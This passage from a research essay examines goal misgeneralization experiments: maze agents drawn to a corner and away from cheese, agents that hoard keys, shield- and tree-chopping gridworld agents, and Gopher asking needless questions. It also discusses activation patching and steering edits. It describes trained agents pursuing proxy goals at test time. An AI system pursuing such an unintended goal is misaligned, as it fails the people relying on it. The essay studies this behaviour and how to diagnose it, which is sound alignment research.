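The second experiment removes location as a factor. In the 2022 version, the training reward was a yellow diagonal line at a random place, and the test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 runs, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to get there.

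The agent often could not see both objects, so this result may not show a preference for colour over shape. Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek point out in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* that the game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the network receives it. A maze square is then two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line completely about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. When either object remained, it was only one to four coloured pixels, too few to show much of a shape.

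These rates allow a rough check on the 89% figure. The table shows how often three hypothetical agents would reach the gem first, assuming that each is equally likely to find either object first when it has no information to guide it.

| Imaginary agent | Runs ending at the gem |
|---|---|
| Detects both objects and has no preference | 65% |
| Detects both and always prefers the gem | 80% to 90%, depending on how often both are invisible |
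| Cannot detect the red line at all | 90% |

With 102 runs, a true rate of 65% would very rarely produce 89% by chance, so the agent did favour the gem. But the result is consistent both with an agent that can't detect the red line and with one that detects it but doesn't pursue it.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a cleaner version, with 5-by-5 mazes, no dead ends, and objects that keep their shapes in the agent's view. Touching either object ended the run. They trained over 1,000 agents and measured skill separately from preference by counting the steps an agent took to reach an object. Trained agents averaged 4 steps, while an agent moving at random averaged 96. When they made one object invisible, an agent still stepped on it about 20% of the time on its way to the other, so reaching an object in 80% of runs counts as a full preference for it.

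Most of the first 100 agents stayed skilled and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still went to the gem. The training runs differed only in their random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels.

The likely explanation is that the network receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either grid. A pure red line on a black background is zero in the green grid, the same as the background. An agent that relies only on the green grid could not detect that line, so its choice of the gem would not be evidence of how it ranks colour and shape.

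This account is incomplete. Among 100 agents trained on black backgrounds, preference between a green and a red line explained only 56% of the variation in preference between the gem and the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents on a red line, which shows up only in the red grid. A yellow line looks identical to it in that grid, so these agents should have preferred the yellow line to a red gem. They split about evenly between the two, and the researchers could not explain why.

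The original 89% is therefore poor evidence that the agent could have gone to the red line. A fairer test of shape needs images in which shapes are visible. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses mazes in which each square is 16 by 16 pixels. The goal objects have three colours and four shapes during training, and testing adds one new colour and two new shapes.

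### When the agent goes to the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to checking retained capability directly. The experiment uses one of the cheese networks, trained with the cheese in the top right 5-by-5 region. To record the network's behavior, the researchers first ran it in 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside that region and the agent had to choose between the cheese and the top right corner. Each of these mazes has a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split.

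The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes, so it ignores the cheese only in some of them.

Three distances helped to predict which it would do. If p is the probability that the agent reaches the cheese, the fitted model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = 1.355 − 1.405a − 0.577b − 0.516c

where a is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square, b is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and c is the straight-line distance between those two. The model was right in 82.4% of mazes, against 71.4% for always predicting that the agent gets the cheese. The coefficients only make sense if the distances are in standard deviations from their averages. On that reading, p is about 0.8 in an average maze and falls to about 0.5 when the cheese is one standard deviation further from the corner. Mini and colleagues warn against trusting the sizes of the coefficients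 and rely on their signs, which stayed the same however they split the data.

It is odd that c matters at all, because the agent has to walk along the corridors, and nearby cheese is no easier to reach if it is behind a wall. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby triggers the agent to pursue it. But this effect is less consistent than that of the corner. When they fitted the model to 13 networks with training regions of different sizes, the coefficient for c was zero in three and positive in one. The coefficient for a was negative in all 13, even for a network trained with the cheese anywhere in a 15-by-15 region.

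Two mazes show how strongly the agent can be drawn to the corner. In one, it went four squares out of its way to get cheese near the corner. In the other, it did not go two squares out of its way for cheese near its starting point.

Some of the 71.4% could be luck, because an agent that wandered around the corner until time ran out might come across cheese nearby. This would also exaggerate the effect of a. The agent's behaviour at the decision square is better evidence because it comes before any such wandering. In 100 mazes, its median probability of turning towards the cheese there was 0.81. This agent can detect cheese outside the region where it found cheese in training, and it can leave its usual route to get it.

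### Channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues then looked for the part of the network responsible. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. By looking at these channels, they found 11 whose patterns move when the cheese moves. In channel 55, for example, positive numbers appear where the cheese is.

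To test whether the agent uses these channels, the researchers applied resampling, a form of activation patching. They ran the network on one maze but replaced the activity in the 11 channels with activity from another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the replacement should not change the agent's behavior when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the cheese is elsewhere in the second maze, the agent should act as though the cheese in its own maze had moved.

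Across 200 mazes, replacing the channels' activations with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases. Activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11%, so the channels also carry a little information about something other than the cheese's position. As a control, the researchers resampled 11 other randomly chosen channels and measured the average change in the agent's action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes.

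| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese matters only in the first row, as it should, though the difference is small. Averaging over every square probably hides much of the difference, because most corridors leave the agent only one sensible way to go, so the cheese affects its action mainly at forks.

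The search for a coin feature in CoinRun left open whether detecting an object can steer the agent. Resampling showed that it can in the mazes. The researchers inserted only values that the network had itself produced in response to real cheese, and this changed where the agent went.

### Sending the agent to another square

Mini and colleagues also tried to steer the agent by hand. They picked a target square and set the corresponding number in channel 55 to 5.5, roughly nine times its usual value at the cheese. Although this changes only one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, the agent often went to the target and ignored the real cheese.

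To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and scored each target square by

P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × π_t)^(1/t)

where t is the number of steps on the shortest path from the start to the target, and π₁ to π_t are the probabilities that the agent makes the correct move at each step. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 with a weaker edit to all 11 channels.

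These scores measure the probability of a correct move at each step, not how often the agent reaches the target. An agent that makes each correct move with probability 0.695 has a 2.6% chance (0.695^10) of completing a ten-step path without deviating. It can still reach the target after pausing or stepping back, so its success rate will be higher, but that rate can't be calculated from the score alone.

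Retargeting was less effective in larger mazes and for squares further from the agent's usual route from the bottom left to the top right. When the researchers resampled the cheese channels from mazes with cheese in the bottom right corner, the agent still usually went to the top right. One of them guessed, without running the statistics, that editing the 11 channels would succeed about half the time for targets in the top left and about 14% of the time for the bottom right.

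Real cheese attracted the agent more strongly than any of these edits did. The network must therefore have other ways of using the cheese's position, and a failed edit does not prove that the agent cannot reach a square.

### Making the agent blind

The team's first edit was simpler. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, with the agent at its starting square both times, and subtracted the second set of activity from the first. The difference is the "cheese vector":

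v = A(with cheese) − A(without cheese)

They then subtracted v from the layer's activity at every step the agent took. At the starting square, this restores the activity for a maze without cheese. Anywhere else it may not, because the layer's activity also depends on where the agent is.

In 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and the agent mostly headed for the top right. When the researchers added random numbers of similar size, the agent's movements became incoherent, so the cheese vector's effect was more specific than general damage to the network.

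Mini and colleagues think that subtracting the vector probably stops the network from detecting cheese at a particular position. If the subtraction instead reduced the agent's attraction to cheese in general, adding the vector should have made the agent seek cheese more, and it did not. The vector from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. In many mazes, the edited agent behaved just like an unedited agent with no cheese to find, although in a few it did not.

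If so, they had made a blind agent. It had the cheese in its input and travelled competently to the corner. Anyone watching only the video would have said that it had kept its capabilities but lost its goal.

The edit is also a kind of invisible-object test. The unedited agent takes the turn towards the cheese far more often than the edited one, so seeing the cheese strongly affects what it does. By contrast, Shah and colleagues found almost no difference in reward when they hid the coin from their CoinRun agents.

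### A belief about the cheese or a motive to get it

The researchers described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. A reader asked why they did not interpret it as the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change such a belief, and giving the agent a false belief could redirect it without changing what it wants.

One of the researchers replied that any motivation must consist of simple operations that are not motivations. By "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant the part of the network that draws the agent towards a place that depends on where the cheese is. A channel that encodes the cheese's position belongs to that part. In support, he added that different cheese channels seem to encourage pursuit under slightly different conditions. The reader accepted that motivation reduces to simple operations, but doubted that editing beliefs would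 reliably control an agent that makes complicated plans.

The belief reading fits the cheese vector better. If the agent already detects the cheese, a second signal of its location adds no information, which would explain why adding the vector had no effect. The belief reading fits the edit to channel 55 less well, because a signal of the cheese's location should not need to be nine times its usual strength to work best.

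The belief reading is enough to establish retained capability, because resampling shows that this network's information about the cheese can change the agent's course. The experiments don't explain why the same information fails to steer the agent when the cheese is far from the corner.

### Where the corner wins

Another researcher looked for the answer near the end of the same network. He compared two mazes that differ by a single wall, so that the way to the cheese is up in one and right in the other. He then searched for channels that responded differently to the two. In the last convolutional layer, one channel was strongly active when the agent should go up, and another when it should go right.

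With the cheese in its training region, the signal to go right was almost always correct. With the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went right about 98% of the time when the signal was strong, but this was the way to the cheese in only about a third of cases and the way to the corner in the rest. The final layers still responded to the signal as they had in training, but the signal no longer reliably indicated the way to the cheese. The fault therefore seems to arise earlier in the network, at least for this channel.

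He then switched off the channel for "up" in 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares, all with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The agent found the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% before. In 15.7% of all the mazes it succeeded where the original agent had failed, and in 3.5% it failed where the original had succeeded.

Switching off a channel adds no new skill, so this looks like good evidence that the agent could have reached the cheese in some of the mazes where it did not. But detection may not explain the result. If switching off the channel weakens the agent's tendency to go up but not its tendency to go right, the agent will end up in the bottom right corner more often whether or not it detects anything there. Repeating the experiment without the cheese and counting visits to that corner would distinguish the two explanations.

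### An agent with several targets

In a follow-up, a different researcher tested how an agent chooses among several objects. The agent learned Heist, a Procgen game in which it collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, to open the locks between it and a gem. The researcher then put it in a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it went for the blue key in 93% of runs.

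In this network, the same channels responded to every object, more strongly for some than for others, so none were equivalent to the cheese channels. Adding a single constant to every activation in a layer was enough to redirect the agent. In one of the later layers, adding 4.8 sent it to the green key in 94% of runs, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52%.

The gem is the closest thing here to a neglected object, and it was the hardest target. The best edit to that layer sent the agent to the gem in only 3% of runs, while an edit to the first layer did so in 50%. An agent that entered an arm at random would find the gem in 25% of runs, and the researcher tried many constants and picked the best, so 50% is modest evidence. The 94% for the green key is well above chance, but it doesn't show whether the agent detected the key. The researcher varied where each object stood within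 its arm. If the green key stayed in the same arm throughout, the edit may only have made the agent turn that way. Moving the objects between arms under the same edit would show whether the agent was following the key or the direction.

The researcher did move the objects between arms when testing a second kind of edit, which targeted places. When the researcher set the activity to zero in the regions corresponding to three of the arms, the agent went into the fourth every time, whatever was there. This shows that editing the network can steer the agent's movement, but it is no evidence that the agent recognizes what it is moving towards.

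### Agents that never had to look

In CoinRun, the coin was always next to the end wall, while in the mazes the cheese could appear in any of 25 squares. A network trained with the cheese only in the corner square would be a closer match to the CoinRun agent.

Langosco and colleagues trained such a network and another with a 2-by-2 region. Mini and colleagues report that neither pursued cheese outside the top right 5-by-5 region, so they left both out of their comparison of networks. They included every network with a region of 3 by 3 or larger.

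The way the generator builds mazes may explain why the change comes there. The top right square is always open, and the square diagonally next to it is always a wall. In a 2-by-2 region, the cheese is therefore either in the corner or one step from it, so an agent that goes to the corner and moves around will find it without needing to detect it. In a 3-by-3 region, the cheese can be on a different branch of the maze, many steps from the corner, so an agent that can detect it has a real advantage.

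If this is right, agents began to pursue cheese in new places once training required them to look for it. The two networks that did not have to look for it may be unable to detect distant cheese, or may detect it without pursuing it. The cheese channels, the retargeting and the cheese vector all come from an agent that had to look for cheese during training.

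## Checking an object the agent still uses: keys and chests

In the keys-and-chests maze game, the agent still uses the chests it supposedly neglects. It picks up any key it touches, but keys earn no reward by themselves. When it touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens, the key disappears and the agent earns a reward. Koch and colleagues adapted the game from Procgen's Heist, trained an agent on mazes with twice as many chests as keys, and then tested it on mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

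Matthew Barnett proposed the experiment in 2019. He expected an agent trained where keys are scarce to learn to seek keys, since it would eventually run into a chest anyway. He also expected it to keep seeking keys where they are plentiful. He compared this to the human craving for calories, which was useful when food was scarce.

The result was close to his prediction. On the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Koch and colleagues described its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

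### Finding a chest and recognizing a spare key

It is doubtful that the CoinRun network detects a moved coin at all. The keys-and-chests agent, by contrast, collects the keys and then reaches the last chest, which would be hard to do reliably without detecting it. The chests it opens on its way to a key are weaker evidence, because a chest opens on contact and even an agent that couldn't detect chests would open some by accident. Training also favored finding chests, because after collecting the last key in a maze, the agent had no other key to head for and would sometimes have missed the final reward if it could not find a chest.

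The dispute is therefore about whether the order in which the agent visits keys and chests shows a wrong goal. An agent can detect every key and every chest without recognizing that a key is spare. To recognize a spare key, it would have to compare the keys it holds with the chests that are left. Training never required this comparison, because there were twice as many chests as keys and every key could open a chest. On the test mazes, half of the keys are spare but look exactly like the rest.

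An agent that cannot compare its number of keys with the number of closed chests might hoard keys even if it were pursuing only chests. As with objects, researchers would need to determine whether the agent is unable to use the information or indifferent to it. They could record how likely the agent is to go for another key as its stock grows and the number of closed chests falls. If the likelihood dropped once the agent held enough keys, the agent would be using the counts to some extent. If it stayed the same, the agent might be unable to compare the counts or might not act on the comparison.

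### The most chests an agent could open

Koch and colleagues also compared returns, meaning the total reward per episode. The average return on the test mazes was much lower than on the training mazes. But each key opens one chest, so the most chests an agent can open is

maximum = min(number of keys, number of chests)

and a raw return means little until it is divided by this maximum. The paper gives the two ratios but not the numbers of keys and chests, so readers cannot make the correction from the paper alone.

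The correction could matter a great deal. For example, an agent might open 80% of the chests it could open in training, and its raw return might then fall by half at test. All three pairs of mazes in the table fit the published ratios.

| Training maze | Test maze | Maximum in training | Maximum at test | Share of the maximum opened at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 5 chests | 5 | 5 | 40% |
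| 6 keys, 12 chests | 6 keys, 3 chests | 6 | 3 | 80% |
| 4 keys, 8 chests | 16 keys, 8 chests | 4 | 8 | 20% |

In the middle row, the agent does exactly as well as before, and its return halves only because the test maze has half as many rewards.

Collecting keys and opening chests in a bad order cannot by itself reduce the number of chests the agent opens. Given enough time, an agent that collects every key and then opens every chest earns the same undiscounted total reward as one that takes the best route. In a comment on the post by jbkjr and Langosco, adamShimi proposed describing the agent this way, "collect all the keys and then open all the chests", and asked whether it actually opens them all.

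If the agent opened nearly all the chests it could, adamShimi's description would fit better than the original one, and the agent would still be pursuing chests, though indirectly. If it opened far fewer, something other than the order must have kept it from opening the rest. It might have run out of time while collecting keys or got stuck.

### The price of a detour

Koch and colleagues point out that taking a longer route reduces the discounted return. With their discount factor of 0.999 per step, a detour that delays a reward by 30 steps reduces its value by about 3% (0.999^30 ≈ 0.97).

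The cost to the whole episode can be smaller still. Suppose an agent on the best route opens three chests after 20, 40 and 60 steps. Its discounted return is

0.999^20 + 0.999^40 + 0.999^60 = 2.883

If the agent spends 30 extra steps on spare keys just before the last chest, the final term becomes 0.999^90 and the return falls to 2.855, a loss of about 1%. If the detour comes before the first chest, delaying all three, the return is 2.797, a loss of 3%. Each step of delay lowers the return by about 0.001 for every chest still to come.

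Such small losses are weak evidence of a wrong goal. An agent that pursued only chests but planned its routes imprecisely could easily waste 30 steps. Training would do little to correct this waste, because a 0.03 difference in return is tiny compared with the effect of opening one more or one fewer chest.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* notes that a short detour for a second key can increase the agent's return by letting it open later chests sooner. For example, if the detour changes the opening times of two chests from 10 and 40 steps to 16 and 30, the return rises from 1.951 to 1.955. Seeing an agent pick up several keys in a row therefore doesn't show that it took the wrong route.

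The direction of the agent's errors is better evidence than how much they hurt its performance. Koch and colleagues report that their agent routinely errs towards keys. An imprecise planner should sometimes err the other way, by leaving a useful key behind or by taking a long route to a chest when a key is close. The pattern suggests a bias, though it could be a habit from the training mazes, where taking a key early was usually right. If goals are defined only by behaviour, a strong enough habit of this kind counts as a goal.

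Researchers could measure the bias by making the detour longer. A spare key that delays the last chest by 100 steps reduces that chest's discounted value by about 10%, and one that delays it by 300 steps reduces it by about 26%. An imprecise planner should turn down detours more often as the delay grows. If an agent accepted detours of up to about 100 steps and refused longer ones, it would be behaving as if a key were worth roughly a tenth of a chest. If it accepted detours of any length, it would either value keys very highly or be following a habit that ignores distance.

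Barnett had also suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-written ones, one that collects keys optimally and one that opens chests optimally. If the trained agent's routes were much closer to those of the key collector, imprecision would be a poor explanation. Comparing routes would also show the difference between the agents on mazes where they open the same number of chests.

### Chasing pictures of keys

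The top right corner of the screen shows the keys the agent has collected. Koch and colleagues report that the agent occasionally tried to collect these keys and spent the rest of the episode trying, while chests remained unopened. They do not report how many times this happened.

This is a perceptual error. The agent mistakes a picture of a key it already has for a key in the maze and gets stuck trying to reach it. Getting stuck is a sign of capability misgeneralization, so these episodes do not support the claim that the agent's capabilities carried over.

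The error fits an attraction to keys, since an agent that stopped looking for keys once it had enough would have ignored the pictures of them. The attraction cannot explain why the agent fails to tell a picture from a real key, but the change in the mazes might. In training, the agent could usually spend a key soon after finding it, so it would rarely have seen a long row of keys in the corner. On the test mazes, the row grows as the agent hoards keys.

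These episodes also reduce the average return. An agent that spends 200 steps pushing towards the corner may leave two chests closed, which affects the average in the same way as two chests left closed while it collects real keys. Hiding the display would remove this error, but the network has no memory and needs the display to tell whether it holds a key. It would be simpler to count these episodes separately and report the return with and without them.

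### Three keys and ten chests, then the reverse

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes a new version of the game that avoids several of these problems. The mazes are 13 by 13 squares, with randomly placed walls. Training-type levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and test-type levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The smaller number is 3 in both, so an agent can open at most 3 chests in either type of level, and the raw returns are comparable.

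An episode ends when the agent has opened three chests or after 128 steps. A chest opened on the last step is still worth about 88% of one opened immediately (0.999^128 = 0.88), so an agent that opens all three gets a return of at least about 2.64 (3 × 0.88). If the return is well below that on a level where the agent can reach everything it needs, the agent left chests unopened.

The random walls sometimes cut off keys or chests, so the true maximum can be below 3. The researchers computed this maximum exactly for each level by checking every order in which an agent could collect three keys and open three chests. The three scarce objects can come in 6 orders, and there are 720 ways to choose and order three of the ten plentiful ones. Keys and chests can be interleaved in 5 ways so that the agent always has a key when it reaches a chest, which gives 6 × 720 × 5 = 21,600 sequences.

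The network also receives separate grids for keys in the maze and keys in the inventory. It can still misread these grids, but a collected key no longer looks the same as one in the maze.

The researchers wanted the exact maximum in order to compute regret:

regret = best possible return on the level − return the agent earned

Regret subtracts the agent's return from the maximum attainable return, instead of dividing by that maximum. The study tests a remedy in which a second program, the adversary, repeatedly selects levels where the agent's regret is high. An agent that collects keys when it should be opening chests has high regret on levels with many keys, so the adversary should select more of those levels.

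For comparison, the researchers trained other agents on a fixed mixture of the two kinds of level. In keys and chests, these agents did badly on test-type levels until such levels made up about 10% of the mixture. The strongest version of the remedy, in which the adversary knew the exact maximum and could make small changes to levels, worked at every nonzero share of test-type levels the researchers tried, down to one in 100,000.

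When the same adversary had to estimate each level's maximum return from the best return so far, it did worse than the fixed mixture. Agents rarely open many chests by luck when there are only three, so the estimate was probably too low and would have made poor play look close to the best possible. An error in the attainable maximum can therefore distort training as well as a reader's judgment of the results.

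The study's theory also implies that imprecise optimization during training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal at test. Its first theorem shows that if test-type levels are rare enough in training, an agent can pursue the proxy everywhere and still score almost as well as possible. Suppose hoarding keys loses the agent one chest in three on test-type levels, and these make up 1% of the training mixture. The average loss is then only about 0.3%, so a training process that stops within 0.3% of the best score may leave the proxy in place. The alternative to a wrong goal therefore has to be the narrower claim that the agent pursues chests at test but does so clumsily.

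### What the new version measured

An agent that pursues the wrong goal and an agent that gets stuck can both have high regret. To tell them apart, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines a proxy reward that gives 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, where η is between 0 and 1. The researchers never trained agents on this reward. The table shows how it could distinguish three hypothetical agents on a test-type level, with η = 0.2 and discounting ignored.

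| Imaginary agent | Keys collected | Chests opened | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens chests efficiently | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Hoards keys | 10 | 1 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Gets stuck early | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The last two agents have the same true reward, and only the proxy reward shows that one of them was busy with something else.

In the experiments, the researchers reported a simpler measure, the average number of keys the agent was carrying. A test-type level has at most three chests, so they took an average above three as a sign that the agent gave keys too much priority. Agents generally carried more keys where they earned less from chests.

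This is better evidence of a wrong goal than a low return alone, but an agent can carry many keys for other reasons. For example, an agent might pick up a key every 8 steps, have five after 40 steps and then get stuck in a corner for the remaining 88. It would carry about 4.1 keys on average, (80 + 440) / 128. An agent that wandered about without finding the chests would also accumulate keys, because it could not use them.

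Agents trained on the fixed mixtures also earned high returns on new levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, so they could find keys and use them to open chests, at least where chests were plentiful. Such an agent should need little further training to stop hoarding, so it would probably meet DeepMind's quick-tuning standard. It is less certain that the agent can find chests as well when there are only three. On a 13-by-13 grid with a quarter of the squares walled off, ten chests fill about 8% of the open squares and three fill about 2%, so an agent that found chests partly by chance would earn much less reward at test.

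This possibility is worth taking seriously because agents trained only on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests did not earn high returns when keys were scarce. They may never have learned to search for a distant key, or they may have gone for chests before they had a key. The opposite shift, from many keys to few, can also reduce an agent's return, and a preference for keys is unlikely to explain that.

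The rule that ends the episode allows a sharper test. A test-type level ends when the agent opens the third chest, so an agent that valued keys for their own sake would collect the remaining keys first. A clumsy chest-seeker standing next to the last chest with a key in hand would have no reason to leave. Training-type levels don't create this conflict, because the agent has already collected all three keys by the time it opens the third chest. Researchers could put agents in that position on test-type levels and count how often they leave to fetch another key. The agent that Koch and colleagues watched collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, much as a key-valuing agent would if their game ended the same way.

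## Checking capability in DeepMind's examples beyond Procgen

Shah and colleagues give five examples from outside the Procgen games, including an agent they trained that hoards shields much as the keys-and-chests agent hoards keys. For each example, they list capabilities that the system keeps while it pursues the wrong goal. Their definition of goal misgeneralization requires the system to keep the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but in most of the examples the list omits the required capability that is most open to doubt.

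### Shields with no monsters left

Monster Gridworld is a 14 by 14 board that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point each time it collides with a monster. If it is carrying a shield, it loses no points and the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. Shields earn no points, but they are worth collecting while monsters remain, because the monsters chase the agent and sometimes move twice in a turn. In one example episode, an agent without a shield lost 4 points in three steps.

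Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, using ten random seeds for each length and at least 3 billion steps of training per agent. They set aside the best and worst seed for each length and ran the agents from the other eight on 100 episodes of 200 steps. For comparison, they ran an agent that moves at random.

Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so the 25-step agents had little experience of a board without them. In the longer test episodes, trained agents often destroy every monster, and after that only apples are worth fetching. Shah and colleagues report from their videos that the 100-step agents then switch almost exclusively to apples. The 100-step and 200-step agents pick up shields about as often as the random agent. The 25-step agents keep fetching shields and collect fewer apples.

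The random agent serves roughly the same purpose as hiding the coin in CoinRun, because it shows how many shields an agent picks up by accident. The estimate is rough because an agent heading for an apple probably covers more ground than one that wanders. Even so, the 25-step agents' higher rate is good evidence that shields still attract them when the shields are useless.

The researchers list collecting apples, collecting shields and dodging monsters as the agents' capabilities. The agents clearly still collect apples, so there is little doubt that they can detect and reach the object they neglect. But the intended goal also requires an agent to change its behaviour once the last monster has gone, and the researchers did not test this ability separately.

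The network receives the board as four separate grids, presumably one each for the agent, monsters, shields and apples. If so, the absence of monsters is easy to detect, because one grid contains only zeros. The 25-step agents' behaviour lies between that of the 200-step agents and that of an agent that always prefers shields. They could be partly responding to the monsters' absence, or they could always be drawn to both shields and apples and go for whichever is closer.

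Averages over groups of episodes cannot show whether the agent ignores the absence of monsters, because at any given step some episodes still have monsters and others do not. Researchers could instead group the steps by how many monsters remain and compare how often the agent goes for a shield in each group. If it did so just as often with no monsters as with three, it would be ignoring their absence.

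Some of the agent's odd choices may also come from carrying an unfamiliar number of shields. The network receives this number as an input, up to a maximum of ten. An agent that no longer loses shields to monsters may soon carry more than it usually did in training. Starting an episode with no monsters and no shields would remove this explanation.

The 100-step agents show that the same kind of network can learn to switch to apples. To meet the quick-tuning standard, a 25-step agent would have to learn the switch much faster than a new network does, and the researchers did not measure this.

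### Learning to leave trees standing

In Tree Gridworld, the agent has to respond to a shortage. It moves around a 10-by-10 grid that starts with ten trees and earns 1 point for each tree it chops down. New trees grow more often when more are standing. With n trees on the grid, up to a maximum of ten, the chance that a new one appears at each step is

r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11))

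| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree at each step | Average wait in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.288 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 0.243 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 0.173 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 0.087 | 11.5 |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |

In the long run, an agent can chop trees only as fast as they grow. It can earn up to 0.29 points per step if it keeps about nine trees standing, but only about 0.09 if it keeps one. If it chops the last tree, it earns 1 point and then, on average, nothing for a million steps. If it leaves that tree standing, another grows within about 12 steps, so even an agent that discounts future reward fairly heavily does better by waiting.

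The researchers never reset the grid and had no separate test phase. One policy learned continuously from 256 copies of the grid, and at any moment they counted everything it had experienced so far as its training. The agent's own progress changed the conditions. At first it moved at random and rarely chopped a tree, so the grids stayed full and chopping faster always increased its reward. It then became good enough to clear most of the grids of trees, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to spare trees when few were left. Shah and colleagues locate the goal misgeneralization at the peak of reward, just before the collapse. They show one run picked at random and report the same pattern with other seeds.

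To track the policy through these stages, they measured its "affinity" for trees:

affinity = (ρ_policy − ρ_random) / (ρ_greedy − ρ_random)

Each ρ is the reward from a 200-step episode on a special grid where every chopped tree grows back at once, keeping the number of trees at n. The three values come from the agent's current policy, a random policy, and a greedy policy that always goes for trees. To take invented figures, if the random policy chops 8 trees, the greedy one 48 and the agent 28, the agent's affinity at that n is (28 − 8) / (48 − 8) = 0.5. The researchers ran each policy 100 times for every n from 1 to 10. Because the agent's chopping couldn't change n, they could measure how it acted at each level of scarcity.

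An agent can have an affinity near 0 either because it is incompetent or because it is holding back. An untrained agent scores near 0 because it cannot chop efficiently. The fully trained agent also scores near 0 when there are one to six trees, but its affinity rises sharply at seven. An agent that can reach trees when there are seven can almost certainly reach them when there are six, so the fully trained agent must be holding back. This is strong evidence that it responds to the number of trees.

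The agent at the peak of reward, by contrast, still had a clear affinity for trees when only one to three were left. Shah and colleagues list its capability as "chopping trees at a given speed", but the intended goal also requires it to slow down when trees become scarce. The agent had rarely encountered a sparse grid before it became competent, so it had little reason to learn this. It may have failed to detect the shortage, or detected it and kept chopping anyway.

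It is doubtful that the network was capable of sustainable chopping all along by the researchers' own quick-tuning standard, even though it did learn to chop sustainably in the end. The published run is itself an example of learning sustainable chopping from scratch, and at the peak of reward the agent still had to go through the whole collapse before learning it. The longer the collapse lasted, the smaller the agent's head start over a new network.

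However, the collapse also deprived the agent of useful experience. If all 256 grids are bare, a new tree appears on one of them about once every 3,900 steps, and the agent can learn little about when to chop from a grid without trees. A slow recovery under these conditions is weak evidence that the agent would have learned slowly from grids with two or three trees. In another version of the experiment, bare grids could not grow new trees, so the agent never recovered and could not have done so at any level of ability. A fair comparison would give the agent from the peak and a new network the same supply of sparse grids.

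### A needless question from Gopher

Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, learned the third task only from a prompt. The prompt describes a computer system that evaluates expressions with "zero or more unknown variables", asks for any values it lacks, and gives the answer once it has them all. It then gives ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns. Shah and colleagues tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns. They used 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns and measured how likely the model was to continue with a question or an answer.

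Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When an expression had no unknowns, it produced a needless question before answering. Given 6 + 2, for example, it output "What's 6?", and after the user replied "6", it gave the answer 8.

The listed capabilities are querying the user and performing arithmetic, and the published transcripts support both. In all three transcripts without an unknown, Gopher asked a needless question and then gave the right result. It made mistakes elsewhere, such as answering −4 instead of 2 when given 6 + u and told that u was −4. Such errors don't explain the needless questions, because Gopher could do the sums in those three transcripts.

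The intended goal also requires Gopher to recognize when nothing is unknown and to answer at once. Its handling of the other expressions is good evidence that it can recognize this. Given −1 + g, it asked for g and not for the number, so it can tell which part is unknown. It then answered after that one question, although every worked example contained two. With three unknowns, it kept asking until it had covered all of them. Gopher therefore seems to keep track of whether anything is still unknown, but it does not act on this in its first reply. The first reply in all ten worked examples is a question, and Gopher may be continuing that pattern.

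For a language model, a change of prompt counts as quick tuning, so a different prompt could have tested the missing ability directly. Replacing one of the ten worked examples with an expression that has no unknowns and is answered immediately would be a better test than just asking for 6 + 2, which would test only the arithmetic. If Gopher then stopped asking needless questions but still asked about real unknowns, it would meet the quick-tuning standard. One example could hardly teach a model to add, so Gopher would have to be capable of at least the arithmetic already.

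Researchers could also keep the examples and add an explicit instruction not to ask about numbers. If Gopher then succeeded, that would show it could do the task and that the worked examples had influenced it more than the more general description had. Failure would be harder to interpret, since the examples might also have more influence than the new instruction. Even without such a test, this is probably the least likely of the five claims about capability to be wrong.

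### Following a partner to the wrong spheres

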